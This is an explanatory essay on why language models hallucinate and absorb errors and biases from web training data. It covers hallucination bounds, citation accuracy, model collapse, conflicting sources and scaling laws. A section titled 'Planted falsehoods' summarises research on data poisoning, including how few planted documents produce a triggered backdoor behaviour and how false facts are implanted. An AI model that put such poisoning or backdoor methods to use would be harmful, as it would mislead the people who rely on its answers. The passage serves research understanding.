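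For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. With 100 million training examples, the third term is about 1.5 points. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least 18% of its answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that would get at most about 20.1% wrong, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below 8%. The guaranteed rate is therefore close to the share of examples seen once only when the collection is very large. The 20% is an illustration, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure it in any corpus.

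The original proof assumes that every training document is accurate and states at most one fact, that the documents are independent samples from a world that never changes, and that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. Real corpora violate most of these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues expect false pages to add errors, in which case the proof's lower bound would still hold.

A further assumption, regularity, is harder to dismiss: no unseen statement can be much more likely to be true than the others. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day, which violates regularity because a model could correctly guess their next lunch. They also proved a weaker version of their result that relies less on regularity, but *Innovation* (2026) points out that it guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough.

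*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in simulations that the error rate depended mainly on calibration and on the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, much as the theory predicts. Making a model put too much probability on facts it had learned well reduced hallucination.

A larger corpus does not necessarily reduce the share of facts seen only once. It repeats some facts that used to be rare, but it also adds new people, meetings and events that appear on only one page. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and most are rare, the share that appears exactly once often stays constant as a dataset grows. Deduplication can even raise this share, because an obituary that five sites have copied word for word appears only once after the copies are removed.

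### How abstaining escapes the bound

The bound applies only to calibrated models, and an assistant does not have to match its training text that closely. In the birthday example, suppose post-training teaches the model to write "I don't know" for everyone it has not seen. It then makes no errors, but it is no longer calibrated, because the original text gives a date in those cases. As a result, δ rises to about 20 percentage points and the bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. As an extreme case, they describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise writes "I don't know".

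Current models vary widely in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and instructed them that they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. Overall, 33.6% of the answers still assigned an invented species to a group. The rate was 0.5% for OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

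Part of the reason is that most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. They also had models answer each of the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the more careful version lower. The researchers propose stating the penalty for an error in each question. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

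### How often a fact has to appear

Invented references to academic papers are among the best-known hallucinations. The seen-once bound does not explain them, because authors' websites, CVs and library indexes mention most papers several times. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may lack capacity, since a network stores paper titles in the same parameters as everything else it has learned.

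In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The models returned 8,913 references, which software checked against library databases and the researchers scored from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they estimated how often a topic appears there from the number of scholarly works on it. In 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to be higher on topics with more works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32.

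For 16 models of known size, Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural school dropout. It also implies that making the model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Size and topic frequency together account for 60% of the variation in scores.

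The smallest models mostly recombined details of well-known works. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models recalled less-cited work. The real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 references, whose accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the cited paper's citation count.

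These are correlations, and the number of works on a topic is a crude measure. A topic with more works also gives a model more chances to name a real paper. Smith also co-founded the service that checked the references, although the other authors audited it and found that it never marked a fake reference as real.

The effect of frequency may fade when the corpus is large enough. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models a prompt with a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Despite the prompt, 17 of the models gave the correct answer more often for countries whose names are common in text. The effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models tested, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Alibaba reports that it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which may be enough text to mention even small countries often. If so, more data corrects errors about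 facts that the new pages keep stating. Capitals are an easy case, though, because even a small country's capital is stated more often than most people's birthdays ever will be.

When a model learns a fact, the variety of the wording matters as well as the number of mentions. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some models trained on one sentence in two fixed formats, and others on 24 different restatements, questions and consequences.

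After training on the fixed sentence, the models could often state a fact but not use it. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 points lower on questions that required drawing a conclusion from the fact than on questions that only required stating it. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. The models were fine-tuned on one fact at a time, so pretraining may work differently. If it works the same way, popular misconceptions have an advantage, because people restate them in their own words on thousands of pages and deduplication doesn't remove those pages.

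### Planted falsehoods

Some people publish falsehoods to change what models learn. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding medical misinformation to the Pile made models trained on it more likely to give harmful medical answers, even when the misinformation made up just 0.001% of the training tokens. Names of specific drugs were among the rarest medical terms that Alber and colleagues counted in the Pile, so there may be little accurate text to counter a lie about one drug.

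In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that adding clean text to the training data did not dilute the effect of planted documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more text in proportion to their size. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to produce the unwanted behaviour, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

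The documents that Souly and colleagues planted taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, not to repeat false facts. Ordinary pages contain no examples of how to continue such a phrase, so they do not contradict the planted documents. Accurate pages would, however, contradict a false claim about a vaccine, and a larger corpus will usually contain more of those pages. The researchers did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

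Models seem to need more documents to learn false facts than true ones. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that making a model treat an invented fact as true typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that less plausible facts needed more. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters accepted 8% of false facts after one document about each, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Both experiments gave extra training to existing models, so they do not settle whether the number of documents needed for a false fact stays constant as the pretraining corpus grows.

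A general benchmark is unlikely to reveal a falsehood planted in the training data. Tian and Rizoiu trained one model on false capital cities and another on the true ones, then tested both on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects. The model trained on false capitals scored 0.31 percentage points lower, within the margin of error.

### Text written by models

When people publish a model's answers, its errors can enter the training data of later models. For example, if a model invents a birthday and someone puts it on a web page, a later model may learn the false date and repeat it. Quality filters may easily let such pages through. The Olmo team's classifier favoured pages that resembled chatbot conversations, so it would probably score chatbot text highly.

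Training on a model's output can also lose rare facts. Suppose a corpus has *n* statements, a model learns their frequencies perfectly, and its developers draw *n* new statements from it to make the next corpus. The probability that a fact that appeared once in the first corpus is missing from the second is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when *n* is large. For a fact that appeared ten times, the probability is about 1 in 22,000. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, a fact that drops out cannot return, so rare facts keep disappearing while common ones survive.

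Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this kind of decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process for several generations. Later models became worse at predicting real text. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data.

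Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They analysed linear regression, a simple method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of others. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the *k*-th generation adds only 1/k² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of one generation. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

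The reply's result makes a complete collapse unlikely, since developers still have the older text, including Common Crawl's archive back to 2008. But keeping the older text doesn't make the new text accurate, and an invented birthday stays in an accumulating corpus. The older text also doesn't cover later events, so for recent facts a model depends on newer pages, some of which other models wrote.

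## Contradictory sources and what a model does with them

When a false claim appears on the web, accurate pages on the same subject usually do too. One article repeats that bats are blind, another explains that they can see, and a model trains on both. The version it later gives depends partly on how many texts support each one and partly on clues in the wording that link an answer to a kind of source.

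### Kinds of disagreement

Two statements truly contradict each other when they concern the same thing at the same time and cannot both be right. Examples are the two pages about bats and two obituaries that give different birthdays for the same man.

A true contradiction has a single right answer regardless of who asks or when, but many other disagreements only look like contradictions. Pages that name Argentina or Spain as the reigning football champions may differ only in their date. Schoolbooks in different countries list five, six or seven continents because they divide the land differently. Each count is right under its own definition, so a good answer would mention the definition. Whether the death penalty is just depends on values, and people who know all the same facts about executions can still disagree about it.

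The type of contradiction is often hard to identify. For example, two pages that give different birthdays for John Smith may be about different people. DynamicQA, a question set from 2024, divides facts into those that are static, those that change over time and those that people dispute. According to a summary in *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026), models are less certain about the disputed facts than about the static ones. Pretraining uses no such labels, so outdated facts, rival definitions and falsehoods all shift the model's probabilities in the same way.

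### What an ideal predictor learns

Suppose 1,000 texts in a corpus differ only in how they answer a question, with 700 giving answer A and 300 giving answer B. As with the nurse's pronouns, a model gets the lowest average loss by matching these proportions, so it gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Giving A a probability of 0.99 would raise the average loss from 0.88 bits to about 2, because each of the 300 texts with answer B would add a large penalty. Pretraining therefore penalises near-certainty about A even if A is true. Doubling the number of texts in the same proportions would not change either probability.

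If the software draws answers at random according to these probabilities, it gives B three times in ten. If it always picks the most likely answer, it gives A every time, which is an improvement if A is true. If A is a popular myth, the 300 correct texts have no effect on the output.

### How a cue changes the answer

Real texts also contain hints about where they come from. Suppose 30% of the pages that answer a medical question are on medical sites and 70% are forum posts. Nine in ten of the medical pages give answer A, and nine in ten of the forum posts give answer B. The overall probability of A is

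P(A) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

A well-trained model would favour B without any hint about the source. If the preceding text clearly comes from a medical page, the probability of A rises to 0.9.

Telling the two kinds of page apart lowers a model's average loss on the answer from 0.92 bits to 0.47 bits. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to learn what medical pages look like, even though nobody has labelled them.

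A single word in a question can change the most likely answer. Suppose the word "dosage" appears on 40% of the medical pages and in 5% of the forum posts, whichever answer they give. About 77% of the pages that contain the word are then medical, and the probability of A on those pages is 0.72. Adding "dosage" to a question would switch the most likely answer from B to A, even if the person asking only meant to be precise.

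Wording has large effects in real models. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, rephrasing a question or adding unrelated prose could substantially change whether a model relied on a memorised fact or on a false statement in the prompt. Cues about the source are only one possible reason. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen model memorise invented pairs of names, such as a mother and her child, always joined by the same meaningless token. The model assigned a high probability to the second name when given the first name and the token, but almost none when given the first name alone. An answer can therefore depend on the words a model learned it with, even if no text in the corpus contradicts it.

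### Formal text and reliable sources

The medical example assumes that a model can tell sources apart and that this affects which facts it learns. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Five texts in one style gave the first version of these details, and five in another style gave the second. The novel-style texts were rather crude, with openings such as "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803". The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 7B on the texts and checked to which version of each detail the model then assigned a higher probability.

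Details from newspaper-style texts won 63.9% of the comparisons with novels and 60.7% of those with social media posts. Scientific reports did about as well, and correctly spelled texts beat misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. Newspapers still beat novels when the test sentences imitated a novel, so the model was not just matching styles.

These preferences are modest, since the models still preferred details from the less formal source about four times in ten. The preference for newspapers over social media ranged from 57.2% to 77.3% across four models, and within the Pythia family it grew with model size.

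Li and colleagues suspected that models favor formal text because it more often agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added plainly worded texts that supported either the newspaper version or the novel version for some of the invented people. They then tested the model on the other invented people, for whom they had added no such texts. The preference for newspapers vanished when the added texts supported the two styles equally, and reversed when nine in ten supported the novels. The model had learned which style agreed with the majority, which is useful only where the majority is right. The researchers tested this only in fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

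A language model can learn to treat an arbitrary label as a sign of reliability. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a Pythia model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two random strings, one used only for statements that were consistent with other training texts about the alias, and the other only for statements that were not. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, each beginning with one of the same strings, and gave it no other evidence about those aliases. The model answered questions about a new alias better if its statement had begun with the string previously used for consistent statements.

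The difference was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. One result also fits poorly with the idea of learned trust. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a string it had never seen than on those with the reliable string. The researchers could not explain this.

Models respond to claims in a prompt in a similarly mixed way. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave models false claims, such as London being the capital of France, in 19 kinds of wording. Formal language and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, while "might be" and "my brother believes" were among the least. But orders to remember the claim and sentences addressed to a small child also worked well, though neither is a sign of a reliable source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found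 in *Whose Facts Win?* that when documents in the prompt conflict, models tend to favour governments and newspapers over individuals, but repeating the individual's claim can reverse this preference.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models also group sources by how truthful they are. Health agencies, encyclopedias and careful newspapers share habits of writing and agree on many facts, so a model can lower its loss by treating them as one kind of author, a "persona". It would then answer a question in the manner of the sources the question resembles, giving a true answer if the question reads like text from a health agency and a conspiracy site's answer if it reads like text from one of those sites.

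Researchers tested Alpaca, a post-trained version of the first LLaMA model, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true, using the model's internal values while it processed the question. The classifier was right up to about 70% of the time. Alpaca answered only about 39% of the questions truthfully, so always predicting a false answer would have been right about 60% of the time. Whether the model will answer truthfully seems to be partly determined as it processes the question, but the signal is weak.

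In a second test, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they fine-tuned it on false answers instead, the share fell to 10%. Learning that blood type does not affect personality gives a model no information about the climate, so the fine-tuning must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge of particular facts.

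That general change may not be a truthful persona. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to contradict the question. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, a change less likely to be noise.

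Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with artificial arithmetic data, where the researchers controlled the training text. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, "3 op 2" gave 5 in a true equation and 1 in a false one. Each equation was attributed to a named author, and some authors mostly used the true meanings while others mostly used the false ones. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on these equations, then had it complete equations for other authors with an operator it had never seen them use.

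When the training text contained a group of authors who were truthful about every operator, the model gave the true answer for a truthful new author. When each author was truthful about different operators, the model tended to give the false answer for even the most truthful new author. The training text included the true answers in both cases, but in the second there was no group of consistently truthful authors to link them.

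The model also seemed to compute both answers before giving one. Joshi and colleagues could recover the true result from its internal values just before the answer at least 91% of the time, and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author was writing. If large models work in the same way, fine-tuning for truthfulness may mostly change which stored answer the model gives, which would explain why a small amount of it has a large effect. But every equation in the arithmetic text was labelled with its author, whereas a real model has to infer the author from the writing.

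### Does training itself favour the correct answer?

If a corpus contains the right and wrong answers equally often, in the same style and format, the 70/30 example suggests that a model should give each a probability of one half. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics.

The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. A solution might reduce 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11, when the right result is 2x + 15. In another version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

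Testing whether a model assigns more probability to the correct solution than to a single wrong one overstates any preference for the truth. Suppose a model gives the correct solution half the probability and divides the other half evenly among twelve possible errors, about 4% each. The model is equally likely to produce a correct or an incorrect solution, but the correct one has the higher probability in every comparison because it is twelve times as probable as any single error.

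Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the corpus-writing program could have produced for a problem, on average 12 of them, and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(error)]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its corpus has a share of exactly 50%, no matter how many errors are possible. The table compares this measure with two pairwise measures, averaged over four training runs.

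| Parameters | Random errors: share against all errors | Random errors: share against the error in the corpus | Random errors: comparisons won | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution over random errors, but its share was only 9 points above 50%. On the two pairwise measures, the excess was 28 and 37 points. The smaller models showed no preference on the full measure, though they may have had a slight one. The smallest models spread probability over wrong answers they had never seen, which lowers their share. Even on a related corpus without errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters reached only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the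 largest size. On a second mathematics corpus, built differently, the share was a similar 59.4% at 86 million parameters, and models showed the preference from 12 million parameters upwards.

The correct solution had no advantage at any size when the false rule was consistent. The shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

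When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the model usually followed the majority. A model with 3.5 million parameters rated the false solution more probable in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the texts, in 85% when it made up 70%, and in 90% when it made up 80%. An ideal predictor would favour the majority answer in every pair, so this small model showed the same tendency as the 70/30 example, but less consistently.

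Scattered errors do much less damage than consistent ones. When only one training solution in five was correct and the other four contained different random errors, the correct solution still had a 36.1% share of the probability in the largest model. Users who receive only the most likely answer benefit further, because the remaining probability is split among the different errors. When the models with 86 million parameters wrote out their most likely solutions, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a consistent false rule.

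#### The explanations that failed

Krestnikov had expected compression to explain the preference. One correct rule covers thousands of problems, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. A model that stores its training text compactly should therefore favour the correct rule, and more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated.

Two experiments seemed to support this until Krestnikov used the full measure. In the first, the wrong solutions came from a varying number of false rules, with one picked at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the proportion of comparisons that the correct solution won from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability only went from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a stored table. As the table grew from one number to 64, the correct solution's share against the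 error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% in the largest model, but its share against all the errors that the table allowed fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. In both experiments, the model had spread its probability across more possible errors, which looked like a preference for the truth in the pairwise measures.

Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference for the truth grows with the complexity of the false system. The paper's first version also claimed that models of every size prefer the truth and that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance, but both claims failed. In the second experiment, the false rule was as consistent as a rule can be when the table had only one number, yet the correct solution still had a share of 55.6%. This rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

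#### Errors that a model can predict

Whether a model can predict an error seems to matter more than how complicated the error is. In another experiment, Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and varied only how the wrong answers in the corpus were chosen. In one version, they were chosen at random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts the wrong answer was off by, a pattern the models could learn.

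In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% with random errors and 43.4% with the learnable pattern. The larger models gave similar results. Patterns that depended on two or three digits were harder to learn and left the share close to 50%. An equally strict pattern that the models never learned had much the same effect as random errors.

A model can have a share below 50% and still prefer the correct answer to the false one. In the same model, the correct answer was almost twice as probable as the wrong answer that the pattern selected. The shares imply probabilities of roughly 43% for the correct answer, 24% for the selected error, and about a third for all other errors together. The model may have moved towards the false pattern, or it may just have become less sure of the correct answer. The saved results do not show which happened, and the two versions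 of the corpus also contained different problems.

On the web, a popular misconception resembles a consistent false rule, because everyone who believes that bats are blind makes the same mistake. Misremembered dates and writing slips are more like random errors, because they vary from person to person. If large models behave like these small ones, pretraining helps them a little against random errors and not at all against misconceptions. A test on ordinary prose gave a similar result. Krestnikov made a second version of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on. Models trained on an equal mix of the two versions assigned a higher probability to the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Writing style could still help models reject misconceptions found mostly in careless writing, but not those that newspapers repeat.

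### Where conflicting facts sit inside a model

A model that has learned two incompatible answers to a question has to select one when it responds. Pham and colleagues looked for where this selection happens inside four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on short biographies of invented people, half of whom had two biographies that named different universities or employers. They trained a second copy of each model on only one biography per person, to compare models with and without conflicting information.

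A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would predict if it stopped after any given layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the predictions of both copies became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the predictions of the copy without a conflict became even more certain, while those of the other became less certain as the second answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern, with the conflict emerging only in the last few layers.

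The researchers then tried to switch the answer by copying internal values from the conflict-free model into the other model. Replacing the values at the best single layer switched between 21% and 67% of the answers about invented people. The same method switched only 14% to 43% of answers when they tested facts about real people and events from DynamicQA, to which they had added false alternatives. Amplifying 30 attention heads, the small units that pass information between positions in the text, worked better, switching at least 84% of the answers about invented people and 48% to 78% of those about real people and events.

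No single set of attention heads seemed to resolve conflicts in general. When Pham and colleagues targeted only the heads that mattered in at least half of the cases, they switched at most 29% of the answers about real people and events. They suggest that a model stores the competing facts in separate circuits and that the prompt determines which circuit produces the stronger signal. This fits the arithmetic experiment, in which both answers were present before the model selected one. Their explanation would also mean a model can answer correctly under one wording while still storing the false answer, which another wording could bring out.

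The search was fairly coarse, so it may have missed a shared mechanism. The researchers also did not examine the parts of each layer that earlier work has linked to recalling facts, and they created the conflicts by training finished models further. Facts that appear thousands of times in pretraining data, in many wordings, may be spread more widely through a model, which could be one reason the answers about real people and events were harder to switch.

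## The argument that more data cannot remove these defects

One response to the faults of web data is to collect so much of it that the faults stop mattering. Jia, Yang and colleagues at Google made this case in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021). They trained ALIGN, a model that matches pictures with text, on 1.8 billion web images, each paired with its alt text, the short description that a page attaches to an image. Some descriptions were useless, such as "thumbnail for version as of 21". Heavy filtering of such text had left an earlier dataset with about a hundredth as many pairs. Jia and colleagues filtered lightly and concluded that the scale of their corpus "can make up for its noise". ALIGN correctly classified 76.4% of the test pictures in ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's own examples.

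ALIGN's training pulled the internal representation of each picture towards that of its own description and pushed it away from those of other descriptions. Useless descriptions pull pictures of motorcycles in different, arbitrary directions, so over millions of pictures these pulls largely cancel, while descriptions that mention motorcycles all pull the same way. Useless descriptions that recur are less likely to cancel, and Jia and colleagues deleted any description that more than ten images shared, such as "1920x1080", rather than relying on scale to deal with them.

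In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) suggest that developers of large language models might do best to include nearly everything in the training data, "even if it's mostly garbage", and let training separate the signal from the noise, because such models have so much spare capacity. They offer this as a possibility, since their own experiments used small models.

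### Random and systematic error

More data does help when errors are scattered. Suppose only 30% of the pages that mention a man's birthday give the right date, and the other 70% are spread evenly over the rest of the year. With three pages, there is about a one in three chance that none is right. With a thousand pages, about 300 give the right date and each wrong date appears about twice. The most common answer is then correct even though most pages are wrong. Krestnikov's models also did much better with scattered errors in mathematics than with a consistent false rule.

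A systematic error leans in one direction, so it does not average out as data is added. Suppose half of a country's pharmacists are men, but 60% of the pharmacists mentioned in its web text are men. An estimate of the men's share from 100 random mentions will be 60%, give or take 5 percentage points. An estimate from a million mentions will be 60%, give or take 0.05 points. The spread shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but the ten-point gap between the web text and the workforce stays the same.

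The typical error combines the two parts. For a sample of *n* mentions,

(typical error)² = (0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.6 × 0.4)/n

The first term is the systematic error and the second is the random error. The typical error is 11.1 points with 100 mentions and 10.0 points with a million, so 10,000 times as much data reduces the error by about one point. A fair sample of just 25 pharmacists would have a typical error of 10 points, the same as an unlimited supply of web text.

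The larger sample can be more misleading. With 100 mentions, the true figure of 50% is about two standard errors from the estimate, so a cautious analyst might still consider it possible. With a million mentions, it is about 200 standard errors away, and an analyst who assumed the mentions were a fair sample would rule it out.

### Where a falling loss leads

A language model's loss also has one part that training can reduce and one that it cannot. Let *p* be the probabilities with which different tokens follow a given passage in the kind of text that the corpus samples, and *q* the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The average loss, also called the cross-entropy, is then

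H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) and KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], each summed over the possible next tokens x.

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss a model incurs because its probabilities, *q*, differ from those of the text, *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Training changes *q* but not *p*, so it can lower the loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to those of the text.

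In the pharmacist example, suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she" when the text gives no other clue. A model that gives "he" a probability of 60%, matching the training text, has an average loss of 0.971 bits, the entropy of that distribution. A model that gives "he" the workforce's true share, 50%, has a loss of 1 bit. Training therefore moves the second model away from the true share, because this lowers the loss by 0.029 bits. The loss formula includes neither the true share nor any judgement about what share would be fair.

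Resnik (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that the field also judges a language model by how closely it matches the text. By this standard, a model that ignores a stereotype in its corpus is slightly worse.

Scaling laws describe how quickly the loss falls as developers enlarge the model and the dataset. A widely used one comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues:

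L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss on new text of the same kind as the corpus, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, a and b are positive constants, which researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data.

In the decomposition, E estimates the entropy of the text, and the other two terms estimate the divergence. A/Nᵃ comes from the limited size of the model and B/Dᵇ from the limited amount of data. If b were 0.3, for instance, ten times as many tokens would halve the last term, and a hundred times as many would cut it to a quarter. More data can remove that term entirely, leaving a model that matches its source text as closely as its size allows. If 60% of the pharmacists in that text are men, a model that matched it perfectly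 would also make 60% of its pharmacists men.

Models trained on real datasets may approach this limit more slowly than the law predicts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, analysed over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters and found diminishing returns when many documents in the training data resembled one another. A page that repeats other pages adds all its tokens to D but little new information. Their revised law makes the terms for model size and data shrink more slowly but keeps E, so redundancy slows a model's approach to the limit without changing the limit.

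### The rapid fall in loss during 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus, and proposes the loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

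Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that these losses use natural logarithms. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

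Observers disagree about the cause of the sudden drop. On the forum LessWrong, gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not allow for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and notes that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

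The drop shows that the models have become better at finding patterns in text, including the differences between careful and careless writing. Even if the whole drop is real, it is not evidence that they have become less biased or more truthful, because the test text is program code, which has little to do with stereotypes about nurses or myths about bats. A lower loss on ordinary web text would not be evidence of this either, because predicting a myth on a page that repeats it also lowers the loss.

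A model's answers can also change a great deal while its loss stays the same. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses, had capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Conversely, in 2026 the loss seems to have broken its earlier trend while two broad measures of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

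### The argument in three premises

The argument against relying on scale can now take a more exact form:

1. Training moves a model towards the distribution of its corpus.
2. That distribution departs systematically from what people want from the model.
3. Added data have the same departure.

If all three premises hold, no amount of added data will produce the desired model, but each premise has exceptions.

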